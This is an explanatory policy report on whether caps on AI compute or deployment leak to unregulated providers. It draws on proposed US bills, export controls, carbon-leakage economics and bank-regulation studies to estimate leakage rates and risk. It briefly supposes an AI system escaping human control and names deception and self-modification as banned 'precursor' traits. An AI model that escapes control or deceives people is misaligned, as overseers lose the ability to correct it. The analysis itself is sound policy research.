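# Can caps on AI computing power or deployment be evaded by moving to unregulated providers?

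## Caps on AI and the ways activity can move around them

Governments that want to slow or restrict artificial intelligence can cap it, which means setting a legal upper limit on an activity rather than taxing it or requiring firms to report it. A compute cap limits the computing power that firms may use to train or run AI models, or the construction of data centres that supply it. A deployment cap limits when firms may offer an AI system to users, based on the system's capability or purpose, the place, or the type of user. Both kinds of cap bind only some providers, which are the firms that supply AI models, AI services or the computing power behind them. The regulatory perimeter separates the firms, places and activities that a rule covers from those it does not, and migration occurs when a rule causes an activity to move across that perimeter. How far a cap reduces risk depends on how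 much activity migrates and what providers outside the perimeter do with it.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, faces a limit of this sort, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, needs a US export licence to sell its advanced chips to Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for such buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but that none had shipped as of May. Chinese developers got around the controls by renting time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only on November 16, with an interim rule. Export controls are not quite a cap, since they limit where chips may go and not how much AI anyone trains, but they are the closest thing to one that AI firms have faced.

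### Units and thresholds

Most AI rules that mention computing power count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

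The H100-equivalent expresses a quantity of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Nvidia's later B200 does a little over twice the arithmetic of an H100, so 1,000 B200s come to about 2,300 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

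A threshold is a level of computing power above which a rule applies, and many of these rules do not ban anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may still sell it. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that level must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A 2025 federal bill, S. 2938, would require testing of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act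 of 2025*, the bill would treat openly publishing a model as deployment, so developers could not avoid the testing requirement by giving a model away.

Rules like these can still push some activity elsewhere, because compliance costs money. But a firm that can comply and carry on has much less reason to leave than one that must stop.

### The proposed caps

Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 would impose mandatory halts on firms. The earlier is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced as S. 4214 on March 25. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Existing centres could keep running, so the bill would cap the growth of computing power without reducing the current stock. The halt has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws that provide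 for federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains of AI with workers, and protect electricity bills, the environment and local communities from new data centres. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

Much depends on what counts as an AI data centre, which the bill defines with two alternative tests. A site qualifies if it serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks built for 20 kilowatts or more, both signs of dense AI hardware. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 of them, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three weeks. The power test alone would therefore allow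 quite large training runs at sites below 20 megawatts, and the vaguer "at scale" test would have to cover them.

The second bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced as S. 5493 on September 23 and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the House terms. The bill generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. European law uses the same threshold, but it requires paperwork from developers who reach it, whereas this bill would make them stop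 work.

A licensing system would follow the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before starting work and would need final approval before public deployment. Companies would also need a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would extend to systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

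The sponsors changed their definition of the AI to be banned while drafting the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The first wording could arguably have covered products already on sale. That matters for migration because people who are used to a service have a reason to look for a substitute if it is banned.

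A third proposal would set the cap by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafts an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits are very low, since training Llama 3.1 405B, by now an old model, took about 38 times the permitted maximum. The 16-chip threshold is consistent with the training cap because a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

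None of the three is law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed no action by the end of August on S. 4214 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, or on its House companion, H.R. 9442, beyond referral to two committees in June. The superintelligence bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. All four texts lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress would be more receptive, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original backers, wants a pause on the agenda from the first day. But President Trump might not sign such a bill. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are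 released, according to The Standard. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the process he set up in June for developers to show models to the government before release is voluntary.

No country today caps the size of a training run. Some places restrict data-centre building, mostly because of concerns about electricity, water and land. The EU caps deployment for certain uses. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work, among other uses. General-purpose chatbots remain on the market because the bans apply only to particular uses.

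### Four exits

A firm or customer limited by a cap may be able to switch to another provider in the same country, depending on what the law covers. The superintelligence bill applies to any person or entity, so no domestic provider could lawfully exceed 10²⁵ operations. Under the looser data-centre moratorium, a developer that could no longer build could still rent space from a company that had built before the halt, which would raise the value of existing data centres. Some of the work would move between companies, but the national stock of computing power would stay roughly the same, as the moratorium intended. A rule that exempted small firms would be easier to evade, because those firms could expand to take on work that the large ones had given up.

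Activity can also move abroad in two ways. A firm can relocate, for example by building its next data centre in the Gulf instead of Texas, or it can stay and shrink while a foreign competitor takes its customers. Legislators have some hold over a firm that relocates, because its owners, staff and bank accounts may still be at home, but they have far less over a foreign competitor. S. 4214 tries to reach both with an export clause on computing hardware, but its construction halt, on an ordinary reading, applies only within the United States.

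The route Chinese developers used, remote access, requires no relocation. It means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. The hardware stays where it is legal and only data crosses the border, so this route is quick to take and hard for customs officials to detect. American developers under a domestic compute cap could likewise rent capacity in a country without one, unless the law covered what they do abroad. Customers of AI services have even easier options. They can use a foreign chatbot online, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware without a provider. Lawmakers have begun to treat renting chips as equivalent to buying them. Lau and colleagues report that the current draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill on chip exports, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips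 to China and remote access to them.

Finally, a firm can stay where it is and keep below the threshold. A developer facing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP can stop a run at 9 × 10²⁴. As algorithms improve, it can also get better performance from the same computing power, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, two years of progress would reduce a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10²⁴. The annual adjustment in the superintelligence bill would let the department lower the threshold in response. Data centres can stay below a limit too. S. 4214 adds together connected sites under common control, so a company could not split one campus among its subsidiaries, but two 19-megawatt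 sites in different counties would each fall below the power threshold.

### What the two sides expect

Critics of a national cap think enough activity could move around it to defeat it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that a cap on American developers would give China the lead. President Trump also sees AI as a contest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call. Other critics would accept limits if other countries shared them. Casar himself acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

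Supporters reply that a pause buys time to write safety rules that do not yet exist. Sanders compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Supporters also say the cap need not stay national. Their superintelligence bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, and would penalise attempts to circumvent the ban. The findings of S. 4214 cite the heads of two AI companies as allies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would favour trying to slow down if other countries did. The sponsors present these statements as support for regulation, but both men are also plainly worried about migration, and a cap on American firms alone would not meet either man's condition.

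Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are a good lever for governing AI because they are physical, countable and made by very few suppliers. But they concede that the approach is limited by evasion and circumvention, and by the risk that strict controls push other countries to build their own supply chains.

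This disagreement is partly about facts, chiefly the leakage rate, which is how much activity starts outside the capped area for each unit that stops inside it. But the two sides also judge a cap by different measures. Suppose a cap removed 100 units of AI training in the United States and China added 20. The world total would fall by 80, which should satisfy someone who fears what the most powerful systems might do wherever they are built. The American lead would shrink by 120, so someone who fears losing to China would consider the cap a failure, however low the leakage rate.

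## How to measure what a cap achieves after activity moves

When some countries limit their carbon emissions, part of their industry may move to countries that do not, and emissions rise there. Climate economists have a standard measure of this, called carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries with limits, divided by the reduction inside them. The leakage rate of an AI cap, usually written L, is the same ratio for the computing power or deployment that the cap limits.

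### From activity to risk

If a cap cuts activity inside the perimeter by Q and the leakage rate is L, outsiders add L × Q and the world total falls by Q(1 − L). At a leakage rate of 0.33, which is close to one estimate for British bank lending, a cut of 100 leads outsiders to add 33, so the total falls by 67. The total would rise only if L were above 1, meaning that outsiders added more than insiders cut. Some climate models have produced leakage rates above 1 for emissions, but the IPCC pointed to studies suggesting that such rates are unlikely in practice.

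Activity outside the perimeter may be riskier than activity inside, for example if an outside developer skips safety tests that an inside developer would have run. Let k be the risk from one unit of activity outside divided by the risk from one unit inside. If each inside unit carries one unit of risk, the cap removes Q units of risk inside and adds LkQ outside, for a net fall of Q(1 − Lk). Total risk rises only if Lk is greater than 1, so the break-even value of k is 1/L. In the example, if outside activity is twice as risky, it adds 66 units of risk and the net fall is 34. It would have to be about three times as risky to cancel the benefit.

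The table gives the change in total risk from an inside cut of 100 units.

| Leakage rate | Outsiders equally risky | Twice as risky | Five times as risky | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −90 | −80 | −50 | 10 |
| 0.33 | −67 | −34 | +65 | 3 |
| 0.75 | −25 | +50 | +275 | 1.3 |

For AI, k is probably harder to estimate than L. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so carbon leakage directly measures harm. The harm from a given amount of computing power varies. Outside developers may be more careless, which would raise k, but they may have weaker models, which would lower it, and the balance could change as their models improve.

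Capped firms may also make their remaining activity safer. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) allows for this by splitting carbon leakage into three parts: how dirty unregulated firms are compared with regulated ones, how much output moves, and how much cleaner the regulated firms become. Suppose regulated steelmakers produce 100 tonnes, emitting one unit per tonne. They cut output by 10 tonnes and equally dirty unregulated firms add 5, so leakage is 5/10, or 50%. If the regulated firms also make their other 90 tonnes 10% cleaner, they cut another 9 units, for a total of 19. Leakage falls to 5/19, or 26%, although the same amount of production has moved.

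Leakage can be much lower when regulated firms also produce more cleanly. For one type of European sheet steel, Ritz estimated leakage of around 75% if regulated firms did not produce more cleanly, and 25–30% if they cut emissions per tonne by about a fifth. An AI cap could benefit in the same way if it came with safety duties for the work that continued, but a plain halt on construction would not.

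### The boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Bank of England adviser, argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that even a well-designed rule sends business elsewhere, because constraining firms puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside the rule. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report he wrote with other economists during the financial crisis, describes this process step by step.

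An effective rule stops banks from doing what they would most like to do, which often lowers their return on capital. Substitutes outside the rules then offer better returns, so business shifts towards them. To keep that business, banks open connected operations outside the rules. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, commercial banks set up conduits and structured investment vehicles, companies that held long-term loans and funded them with short-term borrowing. The outside sector grows quickly in good times, but when a crisis comes, it usually strikes there first. Frightened creditors move their money to the protected banks, and the outside firms have to sell assets in a hurry, which makes the crisis worse.

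Regulators cannot easily close the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms. They could forbid banks to own unregulated firms or lend to them, but a foreign bank could lend instead, or hedge funds could jointly set up a central institution to do so. If unregulated firms remain more profitable for several years, they will find the money to expand. Regulating every financial firm alike would remove the boundary, but the appendix rejects this as incompatible with a market economy, especially if it also required controls on moving money abroad. It adds that supervisors can test a rule by checking whether regulated firms are looking for ways around it, because if they are not, the rule may be having no effect.

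One complaint about such rules is that they take business from "the good guys in white hats" and give it to worse-run firms. The appendix partly accepts this, but argues that bank regulation aims to stop the most important institutions from failing, so it matters less if somebody else makes the risky loan. For example, British regulators were relieved that foreign banks, rather than British ones, had financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development.

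That answer works for only some AI risks. A town that restricts data centres because its grid is overloaded has solved its problem if the developer builds elsewhere. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people everywhere, including in the country that banned the model.

Size thresholds raise a similar difficulty. The appendix proposes that hedge funds above a certain size either accept closer supervision or shrink. It predicts that most will stay small and describes this as a good outcome, because a small, diversified fund can fail without bringing down a market. Developers who keep their training runs just below a threshold would be reacting in the same way. Whether regulators should welcome that depends on whether models of that size are safe and stay safe as algorithms improve.

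### Why leakage can call for a stricter rule

*Macroprudential Policy with Leakages* (Bengui and Bianchi, 2019) shows that relaxing a rule because it leaks can be a mistake. It models a small country whose households borrow from abroad. Foreign lenders lend each household at most a fixed fraction of its current income, part of which comes from local goods that the country cannot export. In a downturn, indebted households spend less, so the price of local goods falls. This lowers incomes, so lenders reduce everyone's credit limit and households have to cut spending again.

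Each household ignores its own small contribution to this spiral and so borrows more than is good for the country. A tax on borrowing would correct the problem, but the government in the model can collect it from only some households, which are otherwise identical to the rest.

Because taxed households borrow less, local prices hold up better in a downturn, credit limits shrink less, and crises become milder for everyone. Untaxed households see that the economy is safer and respond by borrowing more. This leakage comes entirely from the rule's success, without any customers moving or anyone losing business to a rival.

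Bengui and Bianchi prove that, even with this extra borrowing, a small tax leaves everyone better off, including the people who pay it, as long as there is some chance that borrowers will hit their credit limits. How high the tax should be is less clear. Leakage makes each increase less effective, which favors a lower tax, but it also leaves untaxed households deeper in debt and more exposed to a crisis. Preventing a crisis is then worth more, which favors a higher tax.

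Bengui and Bianchi fitted a fuller version of the model to Argentina's economy and to the usual frequency of crises in emerging markets. A tax that reaches everyone reduces the share of years with a crisis from about 5.5% to about 0.5%. That share rises only modestly when half the economy escapes the tax, because the government taxes the other half more heavily. The untaxed households gain the most, since they benefit from a more stable economy without paying the tax. When they are a small minority, their gain is about twice that of the taxed households. The basic results also hold if households can choose to escape the tax at some cost.

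This remedy requires room to tighten, which an AI cap may not have. The government in the model can keep raising the tax on the half it controls until total debt is back near the level it wants. But a regulator that has already stopped all training above 10²⁵ FLOP in its jurisdiction, as the superintelligence bill would, can only lower the threshold, which does nothing about a foreign developer working well above it.

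Outsiders might also behave differently. A foreign laboratory racing to keep up with American ones might slow down if they stopped, which would reduce L or even make it negative. Or it might speed up to take the lead. We can't predict from household borrowing which of these would happen.

### What raises or lowers the leakage rate

What a cap achieves depends heavily on how many other providers customers can switch to. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) models an industry in which a few producers compete and only some of them pay for their emissions. Its equations imply that n outside firms replace n/(n + 1) of the output that regulated firms give up, so one outside firm replaces half and three replace three-quarters. This assumes that all firms sell the same product, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and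 that outside firms have spare capacity. In a simulation of California's electricity market that relaxed some of these assumptions, power plants in other states offset 62–65% of the emissions cut when they were exempt from the rules.

Ritz found that leakage can be much lower when products differ strongly, and tends to be higher when firms compete on price. Either could apply to AI, depending on what the customer needs. A customer who wants a document summarized can switch chatbots in a minute and may hardly notice the difference, while one who needs the strongest available model for research may have no good substitute among providers the cap doesn't cover, at least at first.

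Leakage also depends on the cost of moving. Transport limits shield some regulated industries from outside competition, as Ritz notes of electricity in Europe. An AI model's output crosses borders at almost no cost, but the data centre that produces it is expensive to build and needs a lot of power. Leakage should therefore be fast where foreign data centres have spare capacity and slower where someone has to build them first. An estimate of L made six months after a cap took effect could be far too low for the fifth year.

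Scarce inputs can increase leakage even when no customer changes supplier. If Europe burns less oil and gas, the world price falls and other countries burn more. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) compares this effect with the loss of business to foreign competitors. When fuel producers adjust their output less in response to price, more emissions leak through the fuel market and fewer through competition. In their simulations of EU climate policy, the fuel market is the larger channel unless producers respond strongly to price and buyers barely respond.

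AI chips could play the same part as fuel. When chip factories are running at full capacity, a cap that stops American firms from installing chips leaves more for everyone else. According to *AI chips*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If American buyers stopped and the rest of the world took the whole supply, the rest of the world's share would rise from 28% to 100%, an increase to about 3.6 times its current level. That is an upper limit, because foreign buyers would also need the money, buildings and electricity, and export controls would keep many of the chips out of China. Over several years, chip makers would probably respond to weaker demand by building fewer factories, which would shrink the effect.

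Leakage also depends on how much of the world's activity a cap covers and where customers are. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing, finds a median leakage rate of about 3% but an average of 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of carbon markets, likewise reports that forecasts of leakage are usually lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. An American compute cap would initially cover most of the world's AI computing power, which should limit leakage, but it would also release the most chips for use elsewhere.

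A limit on production stops applying when production moves abroad, but a limit on sales still applies, at least in law, to any foreign firm that serves people in the regulated area. A deployment cap is therefore more likely to keep constraining providers who leave if their customers stay.

### When one developer is enough

The formula Q(1 − Lk) assumes that risk is proportional to activity. That assumption suits harms that add up, such as fraud, spam or the load on power grids. It may be badly wrong if the danger is that a single developer builds a system that escapes human control.

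Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%. A cap that stopped four of the five would reduce it to 10%, so cutting the number of developers by 80% would cut the risk by about three-quarters. Here the proportional formula is still a decent guide. But if each developer had a 90% chance, stopping four of them would only reduce the overall chance from almost 100% to 90%. The cap would then mainly delay the disaster, so it makes more sense to measure its effect in years of delay.

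As a rough estimate, if outside developers start with one tenth of the leaders' computing power and increase it by a factor of g each year, they reach the leaders' present level after ln 10 / ln g years. That is about 2.5 years if g is 2.5, and about 5.7 years if g is 1.5.

These numbers are illustrative. One tenth roughly fits China, which has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The faster growth rate matches the world market, where quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The slower rate might describe a country where export controls limit the supply of chips.

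The cap delays danger by stopping the leaders, who would otherwise reach any dangerous level first. The outsiders would reach today's frontier whether or not the leaders stopped. Suppose the danger begins at ten times the leaders' current computing power. If the leaders' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they would get there in 2.5 years. If they stop, outsiders growing at the same rate would take five years, so the cap delays the danger by 2.5 years. Outsiders growing 1.5-fold a year would take more than 11 years, a delay of almost nine years.

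Migration shortens the delay by speeding up the outsiders, and even a small amount can shorten it a lot. Suppose the leaders have 100 units of computing power and would have added 150 next year, while outsiders have 10 and would have added 5. If a cap blocks the leaders' 150 units and leads outsiders to add 15 instead of 5, the extra 10 units amount to a leakage rate of only 7%. By the proportional formula, the cap keeps 93% of its effect if outsiders are equally risky. But the outsiders' computing power now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 1.5, and if that continues, they will reach today's frontier in 2.5 years instead of 5.7.

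Better algorithms shorten the catch-up time further. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of a each year, the catch-up time becomes ln 10 / (ln g + ln a). Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months, which gives a = 2.8. The catch-up time then falls from 2.5 years to 1.2 in the faster case, and from 5.7 years to 1.6 in the slower one.

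Not every outsider would gain that much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over a decade, but for training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be as little as 20 times. At the scale of 2023's large models, most of the measured gain came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Everyone already has the transformer, so progress could be slower until someone finds a comparable improvement.

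A rival with a tenth of the leaders' computing power works at a far larger scale than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it would probably get most of the benefit, while a very small developer would not. Other evidence does not settle how much scale matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for newer models that match older ones with less computing power, did not have enough models across a wide range of sizes to test this.

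*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists several shortcuts available to outsiders that a count of training operations doesn't capture. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computing power used to train it originally. They can improve a model's answers without further training by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it. They can also use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it could help outsiders catch up with today's best systems if the leaders stopped, but it would help much less in going beyond them.

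## What happened when limits on banks sent lending elsewhere

Nobody has measured the leakage rate of an AI cap, because no country has imposed one. Economists have measured leakage from bank rules, using the detailed records that regulators collect. Banking also resembles AI in that a few large firms do most of the business, and a customer they turn away can often find a supplier that the rules don't cover.

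### The leveraged lending guidance

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm borrowed heavily to buy it. In March 2013, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance that discouraged banks from making the riskiest of these loans. They warned that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. This threshold was not a legal maximum, and it applied only to banks, so a private credit fund could still lend at seven times earnings.

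*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared how the largest and most closely supervised banks, other banks and non-bank lenders reacted to the guidance on leveraged lending. The guidance had little effect for 20 months, until regulators clarified what they expected by publishing answers to banks' frequent questions in November 2014. After that, only the most closely supervised banks cut back. Their share of leveraged lending fell by 11.0 percentage points by number of loans and 5.4 points by volume, so the loans they gave up were probably smaller than average. The non-bank share by volume more than doubled.

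Non-banks' market share can rise even if they replace none of the lending that banks cut, so a change in share doesn't measure the leakage rate. Suppose banks make 90 loans and non-banks make 10. If banks cut back to 70 and non-banks still make 10, the non-bank share rises from 10% to 12.5%. For the share to double this way, the whole market would have to halve, so a share that more than doubled suggests that non-banks did lend more. It is harder to tell how much of the banks' cut they replaced.

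Kim and colleagues found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged loans. Suppose a non-bank lends 100 to an indebted company and has borrowed 70 of that from a bank. The bank loses money only if the loan loses more than 30, so the bank is safer than if it had made the whole loan itself. But it is still exposed, through a lender its regulators do not supervise, to a company they wanted it to avoid.

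Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks, but another study suggests that non-banks lent to riskier companies. *Why Do Firms Borrow Directly from Nonbanks?* (Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier, 2022) examined credit agreements that mid-sized American companies signed between 2010 and 2015. Non-banks made about a third of the loans directly, and the paper attributed two-thirds of that lending to rules that discourage banks from serving unprofitable or heavily indebted companies. Non-banks charged these customers about 1.9 percentage points more interest. They imposed fewer conditions on the borrower's finances during the loan but seem to have checked borrowers more carefully beforehand.

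The two findings are compatible. A non-bank can be as careful as a bank and still end up with worse borrowers, because the rule pushes the borrowers that worried regulators out of banks. An AI cap that stops only the largest training runs would have a similar effect. Developers would have a reason to move those runs, so the projects that leave would be more dangerous on average than those that stay. That would raise k, the risk of outside activity relative to inside activity, even if foreign developers were just as careful.

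The OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance and the 2014 answers on December 5, 2025. They called the guidance too restrictive. They also noted that banks had lost market share to lenders outside the regulators' oversight, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). They also withdrew it because the regulators had never formally submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office had decided that it counted as a rule, as American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* reports. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn the guidance when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared that month.

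The movement of lending to other firms became an argument for repealing the limits on banks. In Bengui and Bianchi's model, a rule that some firms can escape may still be worth keeping, and even tightening, but regulators may disagree when their own banks lose business to firms they can't regulate. Developers restrained by an AI cap would press for repeal in the same way, and they could cite every foreign model release as evidence.

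### British capital requirements

The best estimate of a leakage rate comes from Britain. A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of shareholders' money a bank must have, as a percentage of its loans weighted by risk. With a requirement of 10%, a bank needs £10 of shareholders' money for every £100 of ordinary business loans. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so a higher requirement makes lending more expensive.

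*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses 132 changes in banks' capital requirements in Britain between 1998 and 2007 as a natural experiment. Most countries at the time applied the international minimum of 8% to every bank, but the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, set a separate requirement for each bank and reviewed it every 18 to 36 months. The requirements averaged 10.8% and went as high as 23%. In its reviews, the regulator concentrated on how a bank organised itself and reported its business, and paid little attention to its recent lending, so changes in the requirement were largely unrelated to customers' demand for loans.

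Britain also already had competing banks that were not subject to its capital rules. A foreign bank could operate there through a subsidiary, which is a separate company under British capital rules, or through a branch, which is legally part of the foreign parent and follows its home country's rules. The study covered 173 foreign branches and 104 banks regulated under the British rules, 56 of which were foreign subsidiaries.

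When the regulator raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The banks made fewer loans instead of raising more money from shareholders.

The economists matched each branch with a comparison group of regulated banks that lent to the same industries. A branch that lent mainly to hotels, for example, would be compared mostly with regulated lending to hotels. They then isolated the changes in the group's lending that came from capital requirements, because a boom in hotel building would make branches and regulated banks lend more at the same time, hiding any substitution between them. When tighter requirements reduced the regulated group's lending growth by one percentage point, the branches' lending growth rose by about three.

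That does not mean the branches replaced three times what the banks cut, because the branches were small. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of these loans and the average branch £0.63 billion. Allowing for the numbers of each, the leakage rate is

L ≈ 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33.

The study has six versions of the estimate, with different controls for the state of the economy and for rules in the branches' home countries. They imply leakage rates between 0.30 and 0.36, although the statistical uncertainty around each is wider than this range.

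Aiyar and colleagues think the true figure is probably at least a third, since companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds and shares. They expected those routes to matter less. A lender usually needs local knowledge to assess and monitor a business, and a bank without a British office would lack it. They also looked for signs that regulated banks took over one another's customers and found none. They think this is because the branches, with a typical requirement of 8%, could undercut any British-regulated bank.

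A companion study by the same economists, *Identifying Channels of Credit Substitution When Bank Capital Requirements Are Varied* (2013), examined whether this was real competition or just foreign banks moving loans from their British subsidiaries to their British branches. Many foreign banks had both. Branches responded about twice as strongly when the tighter requirement fell on a subsidiary in their own group. These branches could keep the customer with little effort, and they probably knew about the change weeks or months before other lenders, because the requirements were not public.

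But branches of unrelated banks also stepped in. Making every foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary would therefore not have stopped the leakage, and the economists concluded that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate. They found no evidence that companies turned to the bond or stock markets instead. Under an AI cap, a capped developer's own overseas office would correspond to the branch in the same group, and a foreign rival would correspond to the unrelated branch, so a law that covered only the developer and its overseas office would leave the rival uncapped.

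### Corporate loans and mortgages in the United States

The British data showed how much each bank lent to each industry, but not which loans changed hands. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracks individual loans using a confidential register of syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans shared by several lenders. US regulators record every lender's stake in these loans each year, including those held by non-banks.

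Between 1993 and 2014, the share of syndicated term loans held by non-banks rose from about 20% to about 70%. For much of that time, the largest buyers were collateralised loan obligations, funds that buy corporate loans and pay for them by selling bonds.

To measure the effect of capital rules on loan sales, Irani and colleagues compared banks that held stakes in the same loan in the same year, so the borrower's troubles could not explain why one bank sold its stake and another kept it. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, but the effect was small. A capital ratio one percentage point lower raised the chance of a sale by about 0.16 percentage points, in a market where banks reduced 37% of their stakes in a typical year. For loans that examiners had marked as troubled, which usually require more capital, the increase was about 0.5 percentage points.

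Non-banks bought much of what these banks sold. Where the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was 2.1 points lower, non-banks held 3.25 percentage points more of the loan. That is a noticeable difference, since non-banks' average share was 23% counting each loan equally, but it seems too small to explain most of a rise from 20% to 70%. Irani and colleagues present capital rules as only a partial explanation.

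Weak banks might also have sold loans for reasons unrelated to regulation. To address this, the study looks at June 2012, when US regulators proposed a version of Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, that was stricter than banks had expected. The proposal was especially hard on banks that owned mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect payments on home loans for a fee. Banks that owned a lot of these contracts became more likely to sell stakes in corporate loans in the following quarter. Non-banks' holdings rose more in the loans where those banks took part. This pattern is hard to explain without the proposal, because mortgage servicing rights have little to do with corporate lending.

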